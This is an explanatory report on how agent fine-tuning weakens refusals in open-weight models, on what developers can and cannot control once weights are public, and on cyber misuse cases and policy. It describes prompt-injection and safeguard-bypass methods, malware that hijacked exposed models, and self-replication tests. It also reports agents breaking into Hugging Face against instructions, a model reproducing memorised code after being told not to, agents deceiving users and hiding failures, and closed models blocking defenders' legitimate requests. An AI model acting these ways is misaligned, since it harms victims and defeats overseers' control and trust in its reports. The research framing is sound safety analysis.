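An agent may fail to complete a harmful task because it refuses or because it isn't capable enough. Before training, the three open models completed at most 5.5% of ordinary web tasks, so they probably failed at many harmful ones without refusing them.

The Qwen model is the clearest example of harmful completions rising without a drop in refusals. It completed 9 of the 63 harmful web tasks before training and 36 afterwards, while its refusals rose from two to eight. Six extra refusals are too few to show that training made the model more cautious. GLM's completions doubled from 17 to 34, while its refusals went from two to three.

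After training, Llama refused 5 harmful tasks, down from 20, and completed 39, up from 15. It also got better at the tasks it attempted. It completed 35% of the harmful tasks it didn't refuse before training (15 of 43) and 67% afterwards (39 of 58). If only the number of refusals had changed, Llama would have completed about 20 harmful tasks, and if only its success rate had changed, about 29. These estimates assume that the refused tasks were as hard as the others, which may be wrong. A better control would be the original models' success on WebDojo's harmless tasks, which closely resemble the harmful ones, but the paper reports this only for the fine-tuned agents.

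The coding results are stronger evidence that agent training reduces refusals, because the test was much larger and refusals fell in all five models. Even there, in every model except GLM, harmful completions rose by more than refusals fell.

Two details make the web figures less certain. The prompt for web agents tells the model to "try your best not to reject user's demand", which may be why GLM and Qwen almost never refused even before fine-tuning. Another table in the paper gives different results for the fine-tuned Llama, with 76.2% of harmful tasks completed and none refused. Both tables show a change in the same direction, but their results differ by nine tasks.

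Making an agent more skilled can make it more harmful, even when its weights don't change. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on AgentHarm, a benchmark that grades how fully an agent carries out 176 harmful tasks. Prompting the model to reason before acting raised its refusal rate from 21.6% to 25.6%, but also raised its harm score from 41.9% to 47.8%. Its average score on the tasks it didn't refuse rose from 52.4% to 60.4%. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that refined their own written instructions using feedback from harmless tasks. Their success on harmless tasks rose by 9.6 points on average, but they also took more unsafe actions in response to harmful requests.

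The distinction affects how a developer fixes the problem, though not the harm to a victim. If the model never refused harmful tasks, the developer has to teach it to refuse them rather than restore refusals it had lost.

### The first words of a reply

Hahm and colleagues attribute the lost refusals to a change in how replies begin. Before fine-tuning, every refusal Llama gave on WebDojo started with "I cannot", and 86% of its refusals on the coding test started with "I can't". A web agent's replies normally start with a command, or with a comment naming the button to click. Training on such replies makes those openings more likely for every request, including harmful ones. Once the model has started writing a click command, it will most likely finish it.

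To test this, the researchers had software insert "I can't" at the start of each reply from the fine-tuned Llama. The agent then refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. The inserted words had less effect on the coding test, where refusals rose from 2.6% to 11.1% and the agent still completed 48.1% of the harmful tasks.

Hahm and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to distinguish harmful from harmless chat requests. It responded strongly to words such as "hacking tools", but its output turned negative at the last token before the agent's reply. They infer that the fine-tuned model still detects the harm but doesn't act on it. But when they pushed Llama's activations in the classifier's direction, the agent refused 98% of harmless tasks as well as 96% of harmful ones, so the classifier may have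 found a general tendency to refuse rather than a sense of what is harmful.

### A prefix that restores refusals

The KAIST remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), starts each reply with a sentence that lets the agent either help or refuse. For the Llama web agent, the sentence commits the model to helping with constructive tasks and refusing harmful ones. GPT-4o writes five candidate sentences per round. Each candidate's score is the share of harmless tasks the agent doesn't refuse plus the share of harmful tasks it does. The best candidates serve as examples for the next round.

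PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68.3 points on the web and 44.6 points in coding. Success on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 1.8 points in each, and by no more than five points for any agent. With PING, the Llama web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks and completed 9.5%. When the researchers instead placed an optimised sentence at the end of the user's prompt, the agent refused only 14.3%, which is consistent with their explanation of the role of the first words.

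Coding agents improved less evenly. With PING, Llama refused 35.6% of the harmful coding tasks and Qwen refused 29.9%. WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests, did slightly better on its own for Qwen, at 32.6%. The search for PING's prefixes also used harmful tasks from the same benchmarks as the final test, so it is unclear how well the prefixes work on other kinds of harm.

The scaffold adds PING's sentence to each reply. When a company runs an agent for its customers, the customers can't remove the sentence, but anyone who downloads the weights can write a scaffold that leaves it out. PING can therefore protect a well-meaning operator from the side effects of fine-tuning, but it can't stop an operator who wants the agent to comply with harmful requests. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, although OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss confirmed that further training can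 remove them too.

### Reinforcement learning and newer models

RL can leave ordinary refusals intact while making them easier to bypass. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to search, using rewards like those in Search-R1. On a 100-point scale of how firmly a model refuses, Qwen scored 91.8 before this training and 92.5 after it, while Llama went from 96.2 to 97.1. The trained models often turned a harmful question into a harmless search, for instance about the legal consequences of money laundering. But when the trained Llama searched the web, it sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases.

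The difference appeared when the models were prompted to search before they could start refusing. The trained models then sent a series of harmful queries and scored up to 69.6% lower on query safety than the original models. This supports the idea that the order of refusal and action matters. It doesn't show that RL is safer than SFT, because answering questions with a search engine is very different from clicking through a website.

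Yang and colleagues also found a remedy that changes the weights. During RL, they reduced the reward for queries whose internal representation moved in a direction associated with harmful searches. This restored query safety to its original level without lowering accuracy, and used 0.3% more GPU computation. *SafeSearch* (2025) instead rewards safe queries and penalises unsafe ones. Its 3B and 7B agents produced over 90% fewer harmful outputs than agents trained only to answer correctly, with similar accuracy.

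There is little evidence on larger models. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA on about 1,000 tool-use trajectories and tested it in a scenario where an agent can leak confidential information. Nobody asks the agent to leak anything, so the test measures its own choices, not its refusals. The original model leaked in 4.6% of runs. Training on harmless trajectories raised the rate to 15.5% with trajectories written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.0% with those written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.3% with a sample of ToolACE. Training on trajectories that included harmful actions raised it to 24.9%, and the rate was still 24.6% when those actions were deleted from the data. Dixit used a single prompt for the scenario, so these rates may not hold for other prompts.

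*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) comes closest to repeating the KAIST experiment on a 2026 model. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on harmless examples from the older ToolLLM, ToolAlpaca and ToolACE datasets, and then on the same data with safety examples added. The first three columns of results come from AgentHarm. AgentDojo and AgentDyn test agents on ordinary tasks, with and without hostile instructions planted in the tool results.

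| Training data | Harmful tasks refused | Harm score | Score on harmless tasks | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that worked | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 57.5 | 83.6 | 77.2 | 10.5 | 49.4 |
| Harmless tool use | 27.8 | 45.6 | 63.2 | 36.1 | 4.8 | 25.0 |
| Harmless tool use and safety examples | 75.0 | 20.3 | 83.3 | 42.5 | 0.7 | 6.1 |

Training on harmless data alone left refusals almost unchanged, and the harm score fell. But the agent also got much worse at harmless tasks, and a less capable agent does less damage, which is the reverse of the KAIST problem. ToolACE and ToolAlpaca also weakened a Qwen3.5 model in the SynthAPI experiments. The refusal result therefore doesn't show whether newer models keep their refusals when agent training succeeds.

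### Safety examples in the training data

Adding refusals to the training data can make an agent much more likely to decline harmful requests. The AgentAlign dataset starts with 240 sequences of actions, such as searching the web and then sending an email, that could be part of a harmful activity. Language models write both harmful and harmless requests for each sequence. Claude 3.5 Haiku supplies refusals for the harmful requests, and Mistral Large carries out the harmless ones in a simulated environment. Because both kinds of request use the same tools, the model being trained has to base its decision to refuse on the request's purpose.

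After training on 18,749 examples, including 4,010 from existing tool-use datasets, Qwen2.5-7B refused 85.8% of harmful tasks on AgentHarm, up from 21.6%. It also refused 5.7% of harmless tasks, up from none, but its score on them still rose from 53.4% to 64.2%. Its score on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse fell from 52.4% to 47.3%, so the training mainly changed how often it refused. The side effects varied by model. Ministral-8B's score on harmless tasks fell from 69.1% to 63.3%, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B already tuned for tool use refused 12.5% of harmless tasks.

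*AgentDoG 1.5* trained an agent on 28,705 safety trajectories and about 50,000 harmless ones, after a model trained to judge trajectories had removed safety examples in which the agent mishandled the risk. The refusal rate was 75.0%, compared with 62.5% without this filter. After training on the full mixture, the agent's score on AgentHarm's harmless tasks returned to its original level, but it completed only 6.1% of ordinary tasks on AgentDyn, compared with 25.0% after training on harmless data alone. Testing an agent on only one kind of ordinary work can therefore miss a loss of usefulness caused by safety training.

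A developer may also want to know whether safety training survives later training for helpfulness. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied this with four open-weight models and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Most of the test requests were legitimate but risky if the agent acted carelessly. One asked for a larger dose of a patient's medication without giving the amount, and an untrained agent guessed it. Plaut measured the share of the safety gain that persisted as

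(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

The average was 84%. This is encouraging for anyone who plans to fine-tune a safety-trained agent, but Plaut used DPO on whole trajectories, while the KAIST study used SFT, and Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. Safer models were also consistently less helpful, even when training rewarded both safety and helpfulness, although the data included trajectories that scored well on both.

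### Instructions planted in tool results

A harmful instruction can also reach an agent through its tools. For example, a `track_shipment` tool might return a delivery date followed by an instruction to cancel the customer's other orders. The agent should report the date and ignore the instruction. It shouldn't refuse the customer's request, because she asked for nothing harmful.

Training can target this directly. *ToolHazard* (2026) uses RL with the reward

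R = R_task − R_injected

If each part is scored 0 or 1, an agent that reports the date and ignores the planted sentence gets 1, one that reports the date and cancels the orders gets 0, and one that only cancels the orders gets −1. An agent that does nothing also gets 0, so doing nothing scores lower than completing the task safely.

Planted instructions seem harder to resist than openly harmful requests. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) trains an agent on repaired versions of its own failures. Across five kinds of harmful request, compliance fell from 64–78% to 9–16%. On AgentDojo, which tests planted instructions, attacks worked 77–88% of the time before training and 50–59% after, even though the agent completed far more of its ordinary tasks.

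*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 runs with planted instructions and found that greater capability did not by itself make the models more resistant. The models rarely refused explicitly. Adding warnings to the agent's instructions was the most effective single defence, but, like PING, it works only if the operator includes it.

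## Open-weight agents beyond their developers' control

A hosted agent uses a model that runs on the model developer's computers, so the developer can enforce safeguards such as request filters. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight agent can choose whether to use such safeguards, and the model's developer may not know that the agent exists.

### What a developer gives up at release

If a developer hosts the model behind the bicycle shop's agent, every request, tool result and tool call passes through the developer's systems, because the model has to read or write all of this text. This is true even if the shop runs the scaffold itself. If one account starts cancelling thousands of strangers' orders, the developer can notice and close the account. The table shows what happens to these powers when the weights are public.

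| Developer's action | Hosted model | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The developer can record requests, calls and results | Only the operator can keep a log |
| Filter | A classifier can block a harmful request or call | The operator can remove the classifier |
| Suspend | The developer can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Withdraw | The developer can switch the model off for everyone | Existing copies keep working |
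| Patch | Every user gets the corrected version | Operators can keep the old version |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

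Hosting a model also lets its developer discover misuse. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer could not have seen how they were using it.

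The main thing a developer can still control is the release itself. The Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted time to test and strengthen its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Casper and colleagues favour this kind of staged release because a developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. After the weights are released, Z.ai can publish a safer version and police its own hosted service, but it can't make people who run their own copies switch to the safer version.

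### Who else can still act

Compute providers have some control over the largest models. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, the previous version, has 753 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights need 753 GB of memory, more than the 640 GB on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs. Few people own such hardware, so most operators have to rent it from a provider, who can suspend their accounts. However, providers don't normally inspect what a customer's model is writing, and a criminal's agent may look like any other workload. Providers have no control over a 9B agent, because its weights fit on a good gaming card.

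Many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them. That company can log use, filter content and suspend accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can, but a banned customer can use the same weights elsewhere.

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face can remove a harmful fine-tune or restrict who may download it. Removal makes the model harder to find, but people who already have copies can keep using them.

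Services can restrict what an agent does without identifying the model behind it. The bicycle shop can require a customer's login before `cancel_order` works, limit how many orders one account can cancel per hour and ask for confirmation by email. These measures also stop human intruders and faulty agents. But every shop, hospital and school has to set them up itself, whereas the developer of a hosted model can protect all of them at once by cutting off an abusive user.

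Organisations that run open-weight agents for legitimate work also take on the developer's duties. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access control, logging, monitoring and adversarial testing among these duties.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models depend on the test. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Epoch AI averaged over several months and several leading models, while CAISI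 assessed a single model on its own set of tests.

Public benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis involving the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, found similar trends in public and private tests, but the gap between open and closed models was nearly twice as large in the private ones. Private tests may also understate open models' abilities, because researchers who want to keep their questions private often use third-party hosting companies, some of which may run the models badly.

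For computer security, the most detailed comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

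AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so progress in them doesn't show that the agent could break into a well-defended company. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked security knowledge or because it couldn't sustain a long plan, which agent fine-tuning is meant to help with. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about any other skill from these results.

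GLM-5.3 came out after those tests, and estimates of how far behind it is differ. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed it six to seven months behind on an index of security tests. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cites an estimate by NIST, the US standards institute that includes CAISI, of about four months. The table lists the estimates, including CAISI's assessment that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of a model released six months earlier.

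| What the test covers | Open model | Months behind | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 | CAISI |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | about 6 | CAISI |
| Short security tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 | AISI |
| Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | nearly 7 | AISI |
| Security index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
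| Security tests | GLM-5.3 | about 4 | NIST |

A gap in months doesn't measure how much a model can do. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open model. The Straits Times compares this with nine of ten for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although the two sets of attacks were not identical. The difference was much smaller in Anthropic's test of writing working attacks for known flaws, where GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts and Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking skills, in 14%. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, and it did so for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

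Much of GLM-5.3's strength apparently comes from further training of a design that was already public. SiliconANGLE reports that it has the same architecture as GLM-5.2 but went through more extensive post-training. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). OpenAI had achieved far less when it trained gpt-oss in security. GLM-5.3 probably gained more because it started from a stronger model and its developer had much more data and compute. The result therefore doesn't mean that a hobbyist could have done the same to GLM-5.2, but it does weaken any assumption that a released model has little left to gain.

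Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' own prices. An attacker can therefore make up for some lack of skill by trying more often.

### Cases of misuse

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described an early case, malware called LAMEHUG that sent prompts to the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through Hugging Face's hosted service and ran the Windows commands it returned. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. Nobody had fine-tuned the model. LAMEHUG was barely an agent, since its prompts were fixed in advance, and Hugging Face could in principle have cut off its access to the hosted model.

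A month later, the security company ESET reported ransomware called PromptLock, which used an unmodified gpt-oss-20b to write its attack scripts. Researchers at New York University then said that it was their own experiment, so it shows that the method works but isn't an example of criminal use.

Symantec found a more capable agent in 2026 using a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that the honeypot captured the agent's full instructions when the agent tried to use it. The agent had about 74 tools for scanning the internet, breaking into websites, stealing passwords and managing hijacked machines, and could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. It searched for other people's exposed models, including self-hosted ones, and ran on those, leaving the victims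 to pay for the computing. The instructions presented stealing passwords as ordinary development work to get past commercial models' safeguards. The attackers didn't need fine-tuning because their instructions and tools would work with whatever model the agent found. The honeypot never executed the agent's tools, so the capture doesn't show how well the agent worked against real targets.

It is less clear whether two reports involving Taiwan concern open-weight models. Axios mentions a finding by the security company Dream that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, but "open-source" may describe only the scaffold, which can call a closed model. In November 2026, Acronis' *BOSSAI* described one operator who used 12 coordinated agents to target organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. This shows how much one person can attempt with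 agents, but it is evidence about open-weight models only if the operator used them.

Criminals have fine-tuned open-weight models for other purposes. Casper and colleagues cite text models adapted specifically for malicious tasks, and report that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. But image generators do not act through tools, and a text model that writes convincing fraudulent emails is not necessarily an agent.

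LAMEHUG, PromptLock and Symantec's agent did not use fine-tuning, and tests of the released models help explain why. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, and the testers tried again. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from Moonshot AI, did not stop it from helping with attacks. Such models already refuse few requests, so the loss of refusals described in the previous section makes little difference to attackers who use them.

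The few confirmed cases probably understate how much open-weight agents are used. Anthropic can search its own records for misuse of its models and announce what it finds, but an outsider has to detect an open-weight agent in use, as Symantec did.

An agent can also cause harm when nobody intends it. In 2026, OpenAI's closed agents broke into Hugging Face, against their developer's instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports, separately from the attack tests, Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to. According to The Straits Times, Reuters counted at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived users, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions, but found no evidence that any had escaped its operator's control.

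### Can an agent copy itself?

An agent that could copy itself to new machines without help would be outside its operator's control as well as its developer's. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University gave two open-weight models a scaffold with a command line and told them to replicate themselves. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in nine. A trial counted as a success if a second, working copy of the model was running at the end.

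Replication under these conditions was much easier than escape. The model's files were unprotected on a machine the agent already controlled, and the new copy ran on that same machine. The agent had to find the files, copy them and start a server, which is routine work for a system administrator. The result shows that the models could handle the core technical steps of replication when asked. The experiment didn't test whether they could obtain hardware or would try to replicate on their own.

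RepliBench, which AISI published in April 2025, covers more of the process. Its 20 groups of tasks test whether an agent can get hold of a model's weights, obtain money and computing power, install itself elsewhere and keep running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups when given ten attempts per task. Agents could rent machines in simulated cloud services and copy weights out of poorly protected systems. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would survive for long.

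An open-weight agent can download its own weights from a public site, so it doesn't need to steal them. It still has to find enough hardware, which for a model the size of GLM-5.2 means several linked GPUs with over 750 GB of memory. Symantec's agent avoided needing its own hardware by hijacking models that were already running, although people had designed it to do so. Both sets of replication tests used models much weaker than GLM-5.3, so the failures they recorded may no longer apply.

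### Safeguards built into the weights

Since operators can remove any safeguard outside the model, developers have looked for protection that stays in the weights. One method is to remove dangerous material from the pre-training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this on 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch. They used a list of terms to flag documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, then ran a classifier on some of them. Casper and colleagues report that filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, but also removed many harmless documents.

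The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and adversarial fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text did not fully restore the knowledge. Earlier defences had failed after far less fine-tuning. By the formula from the section on costs, one pass over 300 million tokens with a model of this size takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or nine GPU-hours, which would cost under $20. An attacker's main difficulty would therefore be collecting the text.

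Another weakness of filtering dangerous information out of training data is that it protects less well against misuse of agents than of models without tools. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt. An agent with a search tool regularly adds documents to its own prompt, so it may be able to look up what its developer removed. Filtering still has some value, because a model that has to look everything up may miss connections that an expert would see.

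The results of filtering also vary between projects. Casper and colleagues note that it worked poorly for gpt-oss, and that removing knowledge of a whole scientific field seems to have a more lasting effect than removing a tendency such as toxic language. They leave open whether filtering can work where harmful and useful skills overlap, as in computer security.

Tamper-resistant training takes a different route. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) developed a method called TAR, which practises against attacks during training. The software copies the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would and checks how much of the blocked skill comes back. It then adjusts the original weights θ to reduce

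L = λ₁ E[L_block(attack(θ))] + λ₂ L_retain(θ)

The first term is an average over many simulated attacks, and it is large if the attacked copies recover the skill. The second is large if the model gets worse at ordinary work. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. In the paper's tests, the safeguards still worked after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and a related method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed or prompt format, could defeat protection that had looked durable. A defence trained against simulated attacks may fail against a slightly different one, and an attacker with the weights can try as many variations as they like. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical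 aim is to increase the amount of fine-tuning and data an attacker needs.

None of these methods looks able to block tool use. Removing every example of a tool call from pre-training would not be enough, because GPT-J and LLaMA-7B learned to write calls from fine-tuning alone. A tamper-resistant model would have to resist all such fine-tuning, including a shop's fine-tuning for its own order system, which would remove one of the main reasons for downloading weights. Even then, a scaffold could translate the model's plain text into calls. Developers have a better chance of blocking a narrow body of knowledge that few legitimate users need than of blocking tool use, which nearly every user needs and whose harm depends on what the agent does with it.

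### The rules for people who modify models

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out that figure, the threshold is a third of a fixed amount, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for others.

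Agent fine-tunes use far less compute than the main test's threshold. GLM-5's pre-training and mid-training took roughly 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations, by the same formula as before. The table compares a third of that with some of the training runs from earlier sections. DeepSWE's figure is an upper estimate that assumes its GPUs ran at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second throughout.

| Training run or threshold | Operations |
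|---|---|
| SynthAPI collection, one pass, 9B model | 3.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Strongest SERA model | at most 4.8 × 10²⁰ |
| SynthAPI collection, one pass, GLM-5 | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| DeepSWE's reinforcement learning | at most 1.3 × 10²² |
| Fallback threshold, model without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² |
| A third of GLM-5's training | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |

Fine-tuning GLM-5 on the whole SynthAPI collection would take about 1/1,600 of the compute that would make someone a provider. The fallback threshold is lower, at about $46,000 of GPU time at the speed and price assumed earlier, but it applies only when the original model's training compute is unknown.

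The threshold depends only on the size of a modification, so a brief fine-tune that strips out refusals would never reach it, while a very large and harmless one might. Those who cross it take on duties only for what they changed. The rule spares small companies and hobbyists duties they couldn't meet, but it also means that for most modified agents, nobody has a provider's duties for the modification. Other parts of the AI Act can still apply, for instance if someone turns a general model into a system for a high-risk use such as hiring.

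California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. GLM-5 used less than a tenth of that compute by the estimate above, not counting its final training stages. The law counts compute a developer spends modifying an earlier model. It is less clear about a small fine-tune of someone else's model that had already passed the threshold, although the revenue condition would exempt most people making such fine-tunes from the heavier duties.

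An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Below those thresholds, the original developer would have kept some responsibility for altered versions. Critics objected that developers can't control what strangers do with their weights, but the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024 for other reasons.

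The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of closed models does not yet cover open ones. Ordinary criminal law still applies to anyone who uses an agent to break into a computer, whoever trained the agent, but finding that person is difficult.

### The case for openness and the case against

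Supporters of open weights often judge a release by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds beyond what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics should compare an open model with existing alternatives such as closed models and web search. By this standard, releasing an agent slightly better than those already available does little harm. But many small increases can add up to a large one, as OpenAI's researchers noted in their gpt-oss study. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as what was possible before any open model could carry out a multi-stage attack, would help show the total increase.

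In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging governments not to prohibit open weights. CBS News quotes their argument that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests. "We had to fall back to deploying open-source models", Hugging Face engineer Lewis Tunstall says in Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web*. The Next Web identifies one of these models as GLM-5.2.

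Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can prevent millions more. The Next Web also quotes Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, who replies that this is overstated. He says a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. He concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

Anthropic made a similar argument in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude. It concludes that the model's release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, and concedes that defenders can use the model too. Anthropic had shared its own Mythos Preview only with selected defenders, who found more than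 10,000 flaws in important software. Such a programme could have given Hugging Face the help it needed without giving everyone the same capabilities.

Andrei Kucharavy, who leads security for the Swiss open model Apertus, points out that only a select few can use systems such as Mythos, and thinks open models could help correct the imbalance. A school or small hospital is unlikely to be chosen for access. It may also lack the staff to run a 753-billion-parameter open model, so having the weights alone won't protect it.

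The companies in this debate have a commercial interest in it. Anthropic sells access to closed models, Hugging Face's business depends on open ones, and NVIDIA sells the chips used for both. These interests are a reason to give more weight to AISI and CAISI, which sell neither models nor chips, though they don't make the companies' evidence wrong. AISI supports parts of both cases. It says that open models keep data private, allow safety research that needs access to the weights, and give users a model that no provider can alter or withdraw. It also says that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a permanent risk of misuse.

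Companies that run agents on a closed model risk losing access to it. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in 2026 after the US government restricted who could use it. A company whose agents ran on that model had to find another, while one that had downloaded GLM-5.2 could keep using it. The same article also reports that similar work can cost as little as a quarter as much with GLM-5.2 as with the leading closed models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success.

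In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries about the same independence from developers. He expects criminals to manage teams of hacking agents on private machines, where no provider can watch them. A more capable closed model may be less useful to them if its developer can see what they are doing and shut them out. By AISI's measurements, defenders have roughly four to seven months from when a skill appears in a closed model to when it appears in an open-weight model, which nobody can switch off.
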